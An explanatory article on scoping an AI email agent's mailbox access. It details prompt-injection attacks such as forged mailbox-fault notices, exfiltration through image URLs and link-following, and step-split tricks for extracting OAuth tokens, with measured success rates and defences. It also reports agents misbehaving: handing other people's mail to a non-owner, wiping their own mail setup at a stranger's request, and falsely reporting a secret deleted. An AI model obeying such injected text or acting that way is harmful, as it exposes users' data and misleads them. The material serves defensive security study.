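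Two other readers asked for a way to limit the all-mailboxes version of the new permission to chosen mailboxes through Exchange. The published comments don't answer them, and Microsoft's list of Exchange application roles has no entry for the permission, so an administrator who grants it may find it hard to limit.

### Can a provider enforce draft-only access?

Microsoft's permissions can let an agent draft replies without letting it send them. Microsoft lists `Mail.ReadWrite` as the least privileged permission for creating a draft reply and states that it "does not include permission to send mail". Sending the draft is a separate Graph operation, which an agent without `Mail.Send` can't perform. This limit holds even if the model makes a mistake, a message hijacks the agent, or a thief steals the token.

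In Gmail, any token that lets an agent save a draft also lets it send that draft. Google lists three scopes that each authorise sending an existing draft: `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and the full-mailbox scope. The add-on scope for composing also includes sending.

A developer who wants to give an agent draft-only access to Gmail therefore has to enforce that limit outside the OAuth scopes. The simplest way is to give the model a `create_draft` tool and no `send_email` tool. This works as long as the model can act only through its tools. If the agent can also run code and read its own token, it can call Gmail's send operation directly.

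A stronger design puts the token behind a proxy that accepts requests to save drafts and refuses requests to send. This works only if the agent cannot change the proxy or access the token. Google would still accept a send request from anyone who stole the token, because only the developer's proxy blocks sending.

The remaining option is to give the agent `gmail.readonly` and have it show suggested replies in its own window. The accountant copies the text into Gmail and sends it herself. This is less convenient, but Google will refuse any attempt to send with that token.

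Draft-only access on Graph relies on `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also lets the agent delete mail and edit drafts that the accountant wrote. If she leaves a payment instruction half finished, the agent could change the account number, and she might send it without rereading the whole message. The December change won't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict edits to drafts.

She should also avoid combining it with `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, because a hijacked agent could use a forwarding rule to get around the limit on sending.

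### A Gmail token over IMAP or SMTP

Gmail's narrower scopes work only with the Gmail API. Google's *Restricted Scopes* says that the full-mailbox scope, `mail.google.com`, "includes any usage of IMAP, SMTP, and POP3 protocols" (POP3 is another protocol for collecting mail), and Google's guidance on minimum scopes lists it as the only scope for IMAP and SMTP. If the developer of the accountant's agent replaces her app password with OAuth but keeps the IMAP code, the agent can still read and permanently delete all her mail and send mail from her account, just as it could with the app password, although the consent screen now shows her this access.

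Google tries to discourage apps from using the full-mailbox scope. It tells developers to move to the Gmail API unless their apps need to bypass the trash when deleting mail. It also says that apps using that scope just to send over SMTP violate its minimum-scope policy and should use `gmail.send` instead. An agent that advertises "secure OAuth login" may still have full access, so the user has to check the scope.

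Microsoft offers a narrower application permission for SMTP, `SMTP.SendAsApp`, which covers only sending. Microsoft's *SMTP onboarding to App RBAC* (2025) announced that administrators could limit this permission to groups of mailboxes, with a rollout starting in November 2025. The permission would suit a program that sends payment reminders, but it wouldn't let an agent read a supplier's question.

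### Limits that mail scopes leave out

The accountant might want to tell her agent, "Read supplier mail from this year, but skip anything with a reset link or a login code. Reply only to the person who asked, and send no more than 20 replies a day." She can't set any of these conditions with the standard mail scopes on Gmail and Graph.

- **Recipient:** `gmail.send` and `Mail.Send` don't limit whom the agent writes to.
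- **Subject:** an agent that can read messages about invoices can also read messages about sick leave.
- **Age:** `gmail.readonly` covers a message from 2011 as well as one from this morning.
- **Number sent:** permission to send one reply is also permission to send hundreds, up to whatever general limit the provider sets for the account.
- **Password-reset mail:** a scope that covers message text covers reset links too. The metadata scopes hide the link, but they hide all other text as well, and they still show login codes that a service puts in the subject line.

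*OAuthHub* (2026) finds the same lack of detail across Google's OAuth scopes. It compares the privileges of 62 Google Marketplace apps with the least each app needed, and examines 11 randomly selected OAuth apps more closely. It concludes that Google's scopes are too broad, so apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. The researchers could see only part of the closed-source apps' traffic, but source code from three open-source apps supported their account of what the apps needed.

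A developer can apply the accountant's conditions in the agent software, which could drop messages from unknown senders before the model sees them and refuse any reply to a new address. These filters help, particularly against mistakes by the model. But the provider releases the messages before the software filters them, and a thief with the token can use it without the filters.

### How RFC 9396 could express them

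*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a more detailed way for an app to ask for access. According to the standard, scopes are enough for a request such as reading a profile, but can't express "let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". It adds a parameter, `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects. Each object must have a type, and the provider decides what fields that type can contain.

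A request for the accountant's agent might look like this. The `type` and `actions` fields come from the standard, and the other fields and all the values are invented.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mail_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "senders": ["*@paper-supplier.example", "payments@bank.example"],
    "received_after": "2026-01-01",
    "exclude": ["password_resets", "login_codes"]
  },
  {
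    "type": "mail_access",
    "actions": ["reply"],
    "recipients": ["accounts@paper-supplier.example"],
    "max_per_day": 20
  }
]
```

The first object lets the agent read recent mail from the supplier and the bank. The second lets it reply to the supplier. The request needs two objects because, under the standard, every action in an object applies to everything else the object covers. If one object listed both actions, the agent could reply to the bank as well.

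The accountant could also narrow the request herself, because the standard lets an app leave a value open for the user to choose during consent. The agent might ask to read "a folder", and she could select the one for suppliers. The provider would then attach her choice to the token.

All of this depends on the mail provider, which would have to define the `mail_access` type, show it clearly on the consent screen and check every request against it. Some conditions, such as the date of a message, are easy to check. To exclude password resets, the provider would have to recognise them, and it would probably miss some. To enforce the daily limit, it would have to keep a count for each grant. Even a perfect recipient rule wouldn't stop the agent from telling an approved supplier something it shouldn't.

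An app can't use these requests unless the provider supports them, because a server that follows the standard must refuse types and fields it doesn't recognise. No large mail provider seems to accept such requests for mail at present. Providers that support the standard can list the types they accept in a public metadata field, but Google's reference for its login endpoints has neither this field nor the `authorization_details` parameter. Microsoft's permissions reference describes mail access through named permissions.

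### The smallest grant for the accountant's agent

The accountant may want her agent to sort her mail, summarise it, draft replies or send them. The table gives the smallest practical grant of delegated Graph permissions for each job.

| Job | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by sender and subject, and show the result in the agent's window | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Sort by labelling or moving messages | `gmail.modify`, which can also send | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
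| Summarise messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Draft replies in the agent's window | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Save draft replies in the mailbox | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, which can also send | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Send replies | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send` |

If the agent has to work while she is away, it also needs a refresh token, through `access_type=offline` on Google or `offline_access` on Microsoft.

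Gmail's `gmail.labels` scope lets an agent create a label called "supplier invoices", but putting that label on a message requires `gmail.modify`, which also allows the agent to send mail. The accountant could avoid granting `gmail.modify` by having the agent suggest filters, which she then creates in Gmail herself.

Gmail requires a broader scope for saving drafts than for sending replies. Both `gmail.compose` and `gmail.send` let the agent send email, but `gmail.compose` also lets it read, change and delete the user's drafts. A developer who chooses `gmail.compose` so that the agent only writes drafts still has to block sending in the software, because Gmail will allow it.

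On Graph, she has to choose between `Mail.ReadWrite`, which lets the agent delete mail but not send it, and `Mail.Read` with `Mail.Send`, which lets it send mail but not delete it. `Mail.ReadWrite` seems better for supplier questions, because she can often recover a deleted message but can't count on recalling an email that gives a supplier wrong information.

The metadata scopes aren't enough to answer the question about invoice 2214, because the agent has to find a bank confirmation and read its text. On Gmail, she could start with `gmail.readonly` and copy the agent's suggested replies herself. On Graph, `Mail.ReadWrite` would let the agent save its replies in her drafts folder. With either scope, the agent can read all 40,000 messages.

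To reduce that number, she would have to give the agent a smaller mailbox. The firm could ask suppliers to write to a separate address and connect the agent only to that account. She would also need to avoid using the address to recover other accounts, so that no reset links arrive there. Bank confirmations would still go to her main mailbox, so she would need a rule that copies them to the new one. The agent would then have a few hundred messages to search, and with either provider, a read-only token for the new account would give no access to her tax returns.

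## Hijack: when an incoming message steers the agent

An attacker can hijack the accountant's agent just by emailing her. Security engineers call a program like this a "confused deputy" because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write in a system folder that also held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission.

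A mail provider checks the agent's token in much the same way, and the check doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following. The agent's software often can't determine this either. Hardy's compiler at least received the file name in a separate field identified as user input, whereas a language model receives the accountant's request and the supplier's message as a single block of text.

She wants the agent to respond to what suppliers write. If a supplier asks about invoice 2214, the agent should look it up, but if one asks for a copy of her correspondence with a competitor, the agent should ignore the request. Both requests arrive in a stranger's email, so a rule such as "never act on what an email asks" would block both and make the agent useless for this job.

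### The lethal trifecta, premise by premise

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that has access to it, reads untrusted content and can communicate outward. His argument also relies on a fact about language models, given below as the third premise.

1. **The agent can read private data.** The accountant's agent can read 40,000 messages.
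2. **An attacker can put text in front of the model.** For an email agent, the attacker needs only an address.
3. **The model may follow instructions in that text.** Willison's explanation is that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its origin. They also don't behave the same way every time, so a warning in the system prompt may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday.
4. **The agent can pass data to a place the attacker can see.** An email to the attacker is the obvious way.

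If all four premises hold, an attacker can write a message that tells the agent what to collect and where to send it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the third premise is false, so Willison advises users to remove one of the others.

Removing the private data would mean giving the agent an almost empty mailbox, such as the separate supplier address suggested earlier. A hijacker would find little to steal there, but could still write to suppliers in the firm's name.

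Removing untrusted content is harder for an email agent. The accountant could let it read only mail from known suppliers, but that would block new suppliers as well as strangers. This restriction also wouldn't help if a criminal had taken over a known supplier's mailbox. Limiting the agent to headers wouldn't be enough either, because the sender writes the subject line.

Willison thinks outward communication is generally the easiest of the three to cut. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests, because it relies on fixed rules rather than another model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in this mode. Its security chief said the setting removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

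Completely removing one element therefore prevents data theft, but it doesn't prevent a hijack. An agent with no way to contact the outside world could still delete the accountant's mail, or falsely tell her that a supplier has new bank details.

### Leaks from an agent that can't send mail

An agent without permission to send email may still be able to send information out another way. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an early example from a widely used product. The paper that Wu and colleagues cite for it calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

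Leaks of this kind often carry the data in a web address. Suppose a hijacked agent shows the accountant an answer containing an image, and the image's address includes a client's tax number. Her browser requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the full address. The number leaks without the agent sending an email, and she may see only a small picture.

In May 2026, Willison described a leak of this type in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The message could contain external images, so opening it could send data to an attacker's server. The data could include links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without a login.

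A list of approved web addresses reduces this risk, but the list has to be correct. Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, limited which sites its page could load images from. Researchers found that one approved domain had expired, registered it and received customer data through it. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

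The researcher Ayush Paul found a subtler gap in Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had blocked Claude from visiting addresses it made up, but the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out private information by choosing which links to follow. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

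The accountant's agent could leak mail in these ways even with only `gmail.readonly` access. To prevent this, its developer would also have to remove any web-browsing tool and stop the agent's window from loading outside images.

### Forged notices from the mail system

Many older prompt injections instruct the model to abandon the user's task and do something else. These instructions usually fail because they conflict with the system prompt, the user's request and the model's safety training. Wu and colleagues built an attack that avoids this conflict by making the harmful action look like maintenance.

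The attacker's email imitates a technical notice from a mail system. It falsely claims that the mailbox has a fault, for instance that it is full or that a delivery has failed, and cites a supposed administrative rule that requires the action the attacker wants in order to fix it. If the accountant asks for her latest message, the agent may conclude that it has to fix the fault before it can answer. It forwards some billing records as part of the "repair", then answers her question. She has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

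The attack works because the model infers the state of the mailbox from the text it is given. The software toolkits in the study checked whether a tool call had valid parameters and permissions, but not whether the mailbox was really full.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack with four agent frameworks and six language models. They gave it four aims: forwarding private mail, sending a phishing message to a contact, giving the user a false answer, and either deleting messages or filling the mailbox with junk drafts. They used five attack emails for each combination of framework, model and aim, and the attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials.

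| Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four older templates that tell the model to change tasks | 4.58–8.13% |
| Written by a language model that knows only the goal | 14.38% |
| Written by a language model in the style of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Refined by three automated search methods | 5.00%, 26.04% and 33.13% |
| Forged notice with a maintenance explanation | 73.54% |

An official tone accounts for only a small part of this result. When the researchers removed the false claim about the mailbox but kept the maintenance explanation, the success rate fell to 23.13%, about the same as for the administrator-style attack. Removing only the explanation lowered it to 40.42%.

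The researchers also read the models' written reasoning in all 353 successful trials and judged that in every case the model had treated the false fault as real and as an obstacle to the user's task. Such a uniform result calls for some caution, because the researchers knew which pattern they were looking for, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its choice. The trials with parts of the message removed are better evidence, because there the researchers changed the attack and measured what happened.

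Attacks succeeded against every model more than half the time, from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. False answers were the easiest harm to cause, with a 79.17% success rate, and phishing was the hardest, at 67.5%. Of the 127 failed attacks, 48 failed because the model rejected the claimed fault or the proposed repair, and 28 ended in a refusal or a request for confirmation. Only seven failed because the agent lacked a necessary tool or permission.

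Ordinary mail filters might not catch these messages before the agent reads them. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of them through four popular spam and phishing classifiers, and each flagged between 6 and 11. They suggest that such classifiers look for signs of fraud against people, such as password requests or suspicious links, which these messages don't need.

### What "all 63 applications" means

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 working email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. They ran every application on Gmail with each of the six models, and ran the compatible ones on ten mail services with GPT-5.2. They hijacked all 870 combinations of application, model and mail service.

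For each combination, the researchers counted how many attack emails they needed before one worked. The average was 1.84 in the Gmail tests and 1.89 across the mail services. The claim that they hijacked every application therefore means that at least one attack worked on each, not that every attack succeeded. On Gmail, 378 successes took 696 attempts, or about 54% per attempt. This is lower than the rate in the controlled trials, but an attacker whose first email fails can easily send another.

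Fifty-seven of the applications carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations. That should have interfered with this test, in which an attack succeeded if private mail reached the attacker. Wu and colleagues don't say whether anyone approved sending it.

Many of the applications are well known to developers, and 41 have at least 1,000 "stars" on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. But searching code-sharing sites favours open projects, so the result may not apply to the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their mail services.

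The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it. The reports led to 16 CVE IDs, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were still unfixed at publication, so the researchers withheld the IDs to avoid pointing attackers to the flaws.

### Why LivePI found lower rates

Zhao and colleagues got much lower figures for email in LivePI, their test of the OpenClaw agent on a live server. They combined ten ways of writing an injection with five harmful goals, for 50 email cases per model. They also tried each goal once in each of three group-chat services.

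| Model | Success by email (50 cases) | Success by group chat (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 100% |

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues also got low success rates, between 4.58% and 8.13%, when they used older attacks. LivePI's injections include fake approvals and hidden checklist items, but apparently nothing like the forged mailbox faults. Models may also be more likely to refuse some of LivePI's goals, such as turning off a firewall or transferring cryptocurrency, than a request to forward a message for "diagnostics". The success rate seems to depend at least as much on the attack as on the model.

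LivePI's ranking of the models is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Claude's 2% is one success in 50 and GPT's 20% is ten in 50, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results would vary.

The group-chat column shows another, simple case of the confused deputy. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw's code labelled messages from group members as coming from the user, but labelled email as the output of a tool. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent instructions with the owner's authority. Correct labels appear to help, since the same models resisted most of the email attacks, but they don't stop every attack.

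### Agents that comply when someone asks

An attacker may not need a technical disguise. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*) ran six OpenClaw agents with real email accounts and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The researchers could reach the agents by email and on Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

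One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained that one of his emails had gone missing and claimed to be short of time. He asked for a table of all messages since the previous day, saying he could search it faster himself. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of messages, Ash also gave him the contents of nine unrelated emails.

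Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, and the team had planted private details in the owner's emails. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for the social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis gave it unredacted, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. It seems to have reacted to how sensitive the request sounded rather than to what the email contained.

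In the third case, a researcher told Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and after the researcher kept pressing, it suggested wiping its whole local mail setup. It asked for confirmation first, but from the researcher, who wasn't its owner. She agreed, and Ash destroyed its own access to the mailbox. The owner had to set up the mail software again by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. False reports of this kind matter for audit logs.

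These cases prove that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues don't claim to show how often. The setup was also unusually permissive. OpenClaw's guidance advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels, and these agents could run any command on their machines.

Much of the pressure came through chat, but a supplier could write the same things in an email. The accountant's agent could plausibly receive a request like "I've lost our correspondence, please send me everything from this week." Some honest suppliers will send that request too, so a filter that looks for malicious wording won't catch it.

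### What a hijacker could do with each grant

The table shows which harms each grant makes possible once a hostile message has steered the accountant's agent. One row combines reading and sending, because the agent needs both permissions to answer suppliers by itself.

| Grant | Leak of private mail | Phishing from her address | Deletion | False summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Not by email, but possible through web pages or images | No | No | Yes |
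| Draft-only, on Microsoft Graph | As for read-only, or in a draft that she sends | Only if she sends the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Send-only | Only data the agent has from elsewhere | Yes | No | Not of her mail, which it can't read |
| Read and send | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft-only row covers only Graph, where the permission to save drafts also allows deletion, because Gmail has no draft-only scope.

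A send-only agent can't read the attacker's email, so the hostile text would have to reach it another way, such as through a form on the firm's website. An attacker would still benefit from sending email in the accountant's name. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers got an agent to send deceptive messages from its owner's account to the owner's contacts.

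Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent false summaries if the agent can still read email. Suppose a hostile email leads a read-only agent to tell the accountant that the paper supplier has changed banks. She may then type the new account number into the firm's banking page herself. This type of attack had the highest success rate in the forged-notice trials. Requiring her to approve every outgoing email wouldn't prevent it, because no email goes out. She could protect herself by opening the original message and calling the supplier on a number she already has.

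Draft-only access has a similar weakness. A hijacked agent can still draft a phishing email, but it can't send it, which is a large improvement if she reads each draft and its recipient. The Copilot Cowork leak suggests that a draft containing an outside image might also leak data when she opens it, depending on how her mail program handles images in drafts.

### Better models and better filters

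Model developers train their models to resist injected instructions, and some models clearly resist them better than others. Willison reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models ran in Claude Code, a programming agent, with its "auto mode" deciding which actions could proceed without the user. The attacks came from 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs had withheld from Anthropic.

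This is much better than the 57.5% to 85% that Wu and colleagues found with earlier models, but the two tests aren't comparable. Trajectory Labs tested a programming agent, and auto mode adds its own check, so we can't tell from the result how much the models' training helped. Willison wants more independent confirmation. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step that secretly steals data. An email agent faces the same difficulty whenever a harmful request looks like routine work.

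Filters are meant to catch hostile text before the model acts on it. Willison objects to products that advertise a 95% detection rate, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 20 different messages has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

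Wu and colleagues repeated their 480 trials with each of several defences in place. Most filters scored far below 95% against the forged notices.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Four general methods that mark email as untrusted or repeat the user's task | 71.25–72.92% |
| An instruction not to rely on unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| Three detectors based on language models | 69.58–71.04% |
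| AlignmentCheck, which looks for actions that depart from the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to those the task needs | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, which checks the claimed fault with the mail provider | 0% |

Warnings and detectors leave the model to decide whether the mailbox is really full, which it can't determine from the email alone. AlignmentCheck and Progent do better because they check the agent's actions before it takes them.

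### Checking the facts before acting

EmailStateGuard, the researchers' prototype, runs two checks before a risky action. It first queries the mail provider to see whether the fault claimed in the email exists, for example by reading how much storage the mailbox is using. If the provider's data contradicts the email, the prototype blocks the action. If the fault is real, the prototype checks whether the action, its recipient and its extent make sense for the user's task. A full mailbox might justify deleting old newsletters, but not sending a "backup" to an unknown address.

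This attack failed in all 480 trials, which is a strong result. But Wu and colleagues designed the defence after studying the attack, and they don't report testing it against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The first check also covers only claims that a mail provider can confirm. A message that says "our bank details have changed" makes no claim about the mailbox, so only the second check could stop the agent from acting on it.

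The study doesn't measure how often any of these defences interferes with legitimate work, which matters because a version of EmailStateGuard that blocked every outgoing message would also score zero.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often the defence they built for LivePI interrupts ordinary work. The defence scans incoming text for known injection patterns, then applies fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or hold it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack in the benchmark. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, it interrupted 1% of the 899 tool calls, holding eight for review and blocking one.

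That is a small burden, though it would probably be larger for an email user. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their own test environment, and those rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. They expect more interruptions where there is more to protect. For the accountant, a rule that held every email containing an amount of money would interrupt most of the agent's replies to suppliers.

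People who run agents themselves tend to recommend several measures together. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 543 suggestions from Reddit discussions of OpenClaw and sorted them into seven strategies, including narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and limits on network access. The researchers didn't test whether the advice works.

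### Keeping a stranger's text away from decisions

A more fundamental defence is to accept that a hostile email may deceive the model and to design the agent so that this can't change what it does. CaMeL, a 2025 design that Willison calls "a promising new direction", does this by deriving the sequence of actions from the user's request alone. Text from emails can supply values for those actions but can't add new ones.

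A simplified version for the accountant's agent might work like this.

1. She asks the agent to answer the paper supplier's latest question about a payment. Before reading any mail, the software fixes the steps: find the message, extract an invoice number, look up the payment, and reply to the supplier.
2. A model without any tools reads the supplier's message. It can return only an invoice number or "none".
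3. Ordinary code checks that 2214 has the right format and belongs to an invoice from this supplier, then looks up the payment date in the firm's records.
4. The code puts the date into a standard sentence and sends it to the address the firm has on file.

If the message contains a forged notice about a full mailbox, the model in step 2 may treat it as genuine, but it can't act on it. It has no tool for forwarding or deleting mail, and it can return only an invoice number, not a request to "back up" her messages. At worst, it returns the wrong number. The check in step 3 would then stop a supplier from learning about another firm's invoices, but the supplier could still get an answer about the wrong invoice of its own.

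Fixed steps make the agent less flexible. A supplier who asks why a payment came up short needs an explanation, perhaps one that refers to a credit note and two earlier emails, and the fixed steps can't produce it. The developer could add a sequence for that question and others, but some messages will always fall outside the plan, and the agent would have to leave them for the accountant. She would also depend on the developer to build the agent this way. Willison notes that such designs don't help users who connect tools from different sources themselves, because no single developer controls how text moves from one tool to another.

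## Credential theft: when the secret leaves the agent

The filters, fixed steps and approval gates that restrain a hijacked agent all run in the software around the model. A thief who has copied the agent's credential can bypass that software by connecting directly to the mail provider, which enforces only the limits attached to the credential.

Suppose the accountant's agent has a Gmail token that lets it read and send email, and its developer has added three rules. The agent may write only to addresses the firm has on file, may send at most 20 emails a day, and must hold any email that mentions bank details until the accountant approves it. A hijacker who wants to send every client a new account number has to fool the model and then get past all three rules. A thief with the token could send that email to every client in one evening, because Gmail doesn't apply the developer's rules.

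The last row of the table refers to the agent trace, which is the agent software's record of what the model read, decided and called.

| | Hijacker | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Do the credential's scopes limit the attacker? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent's list of tools? | Yes | No |
| Do the agent's rules and approval gates? | Yes, if they run outside the model | No |
| Does switching off the agent stop the attack? | Yes | No |
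| Does the agent trace record the attack? | It should | No |

Theft is also more reliable than hijacking the agent, which fails whenever the model detects the hostile message. A thief uses the credential without going through the model, so the requests work until the credential expires or someone revokes it.

A hijack can still do more damage than credential theft if the agent has other tools. If the accountant's agent can also open the firm's shared files, a hijacker may be able to reach them. A thief with only the mailbox credential can reach just the mailbox and any accounts they can reset through it.

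How much a thief has to steal depends on the credential. An app password works with only the email address. An access token works by itself, but usually for only about an hour. To use a refresh token, the thief normally also needs the agent software's client ID and client secret, which are often stored on the same machine.

### Files, variables, context and chat

*Phishing the agent* (2026), by Kirk and Daly, researchers at the identity-management company Okta, notes that when a service doesn't offer OAuth, the OpenClaw agent can store the secret in its configuration file. OpenClaw doesn't encrypt this file, and the agent can read it. Malware can therefore copy the file, or someone can talk the agent into revealing what it contains.

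Google's threat researchers found that criminals using password-stealing malware have begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The researchers also found a criminal server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services.

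Some developers instead put the secret in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This keeps the secret out of files that a developer might share by accident. But if the agent can run commands, it can usually print the variable with one short command.

A secret can also enter the model's context when the user types it into the conversation or a tool returns it. The model can then repeat it in a reply, a web form or an email. The agent software also sends the secret to the company that runs the model each time the model takes another turn.

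An attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and asked the agent for the key to its model provider's service. Biometric Update reports that the agent revealed the key and the attacker used it for about three weeks. METR valued the credits used at about $600,000. The key gave access to a model rather than a mailbox, but an agent with a mailbox token in its context could reveal the token in the same way.

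Credentials can also leak through chat, particularly when people control an agent from their phone. In one Okta test, OpenClaw needed to log in to X, the social network, and asked the user to type the login details into Telegram. Telegram bot chats aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram could read the password, as could anyone who later got into the chat.

A browser logged in to webmail also holds a secret: a session cookie, which the site uses to recognize that the user has already logged in. When Kirk and Daly asked an agent to search X, it opened a separate browser profile that had no cookie, then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the user's own browser. The attempt failed for technical reasons, but the agent had been willing to move a login from one place to another.

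### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

Okta's most detailed test, which ran OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6, rested on two large assumptions. The user had given the agent full access to a Mac, including Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and tokens, and an attacker had taken over the Telegram account from which the user controlled the agent.

Models often refuse to send secrets, so the researchers split the request into steps that looked safer. The agent first displayed an OAuth refresh token on the computer's own screen. After a reset cleared its memory of this, it sent a screenshot showing the token to the Telegram chat. The agent seems to have judged each step separately, and neither looked like giving a token to a stranger.

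Keychain is a much better place for a token than an unencrypted file, and Kirk and Daly recommend it over pasting secrets into chat. It protects the token from a thief who copies the agent's folder. It didn't help in this test because the user had given the agent permission to open Keychain.

In another test, which took less effort, the researchers asked an agent for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, and it supplied the token. The agent correctly warned them that showing the token in Telegram was a security risk and advised them to revoke it, but only after it had posted the token in the chat.

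The third leak happened without an attacker, when the researchers told an agent to fill in the enquiry form on a website they had built for an imaginary pie business. The agent typed every secret it had into the email field, including passwords and keys. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers left out the usual safety restrictions, so most commercial agents would probably do better.

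Kirk and Daly don't give success rates, and they report that Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious afterwards. One agent said it had live credentials in its context but refused to write code that would expose them. In *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk told IT Brew that an attacker has to work "long and slow". Okta has an interest in the result because it sells products for controlling agents' access. Still, the tests are good evidence that a model's refusals aren't enough to protect a secret.

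### Companies that hold many users' tokens

If the accountant uses an agent that runs on a company's servers, her refresh token is stored there with the tokens of the company's other customers. Someone could steal it from those servers even if her own computer is secure. This happened to customers of several companies in 2025 and 2026.

#### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft makes Drift, a chat product for sales teams. The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft hadn't explained how they got into the GitHub account.

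From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). On 9 August they also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to access email in what Google calls "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. They couldn't reach anyone else's mail at the same companies, because each token covered only the account that had connected to Drift.

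Salesloft first indicated that the campaign didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Salesforce, so a customer who had connected only a mailbox had little reason to worry. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had accessed email 19 days earlier, and Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens.

#### Vercel, April 2026

The Vercel case began when an employee of the website-hosting company tried Context.ai's office suite, whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. *Security Update* (2026), a statement by Context.ai, says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

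In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment. It hired a forensic firm, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. It didn't realise until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down its servers couldn't disable any stolen tokens, because Google decides whether a Google token works.

The intruder used one of the tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) says the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel had stored these variables in a form its systems could turn back into plain text.

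Neither company says whether the attacker read the employee's mail or how a token led to control of the whole account. A sign-in link in the inbox could explain the takeover, but neither company's statement confirms this. Trend Micro dates the first infection at Context.ai to about February 2026, roughly two months before Vercel's announcement on 19 April. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

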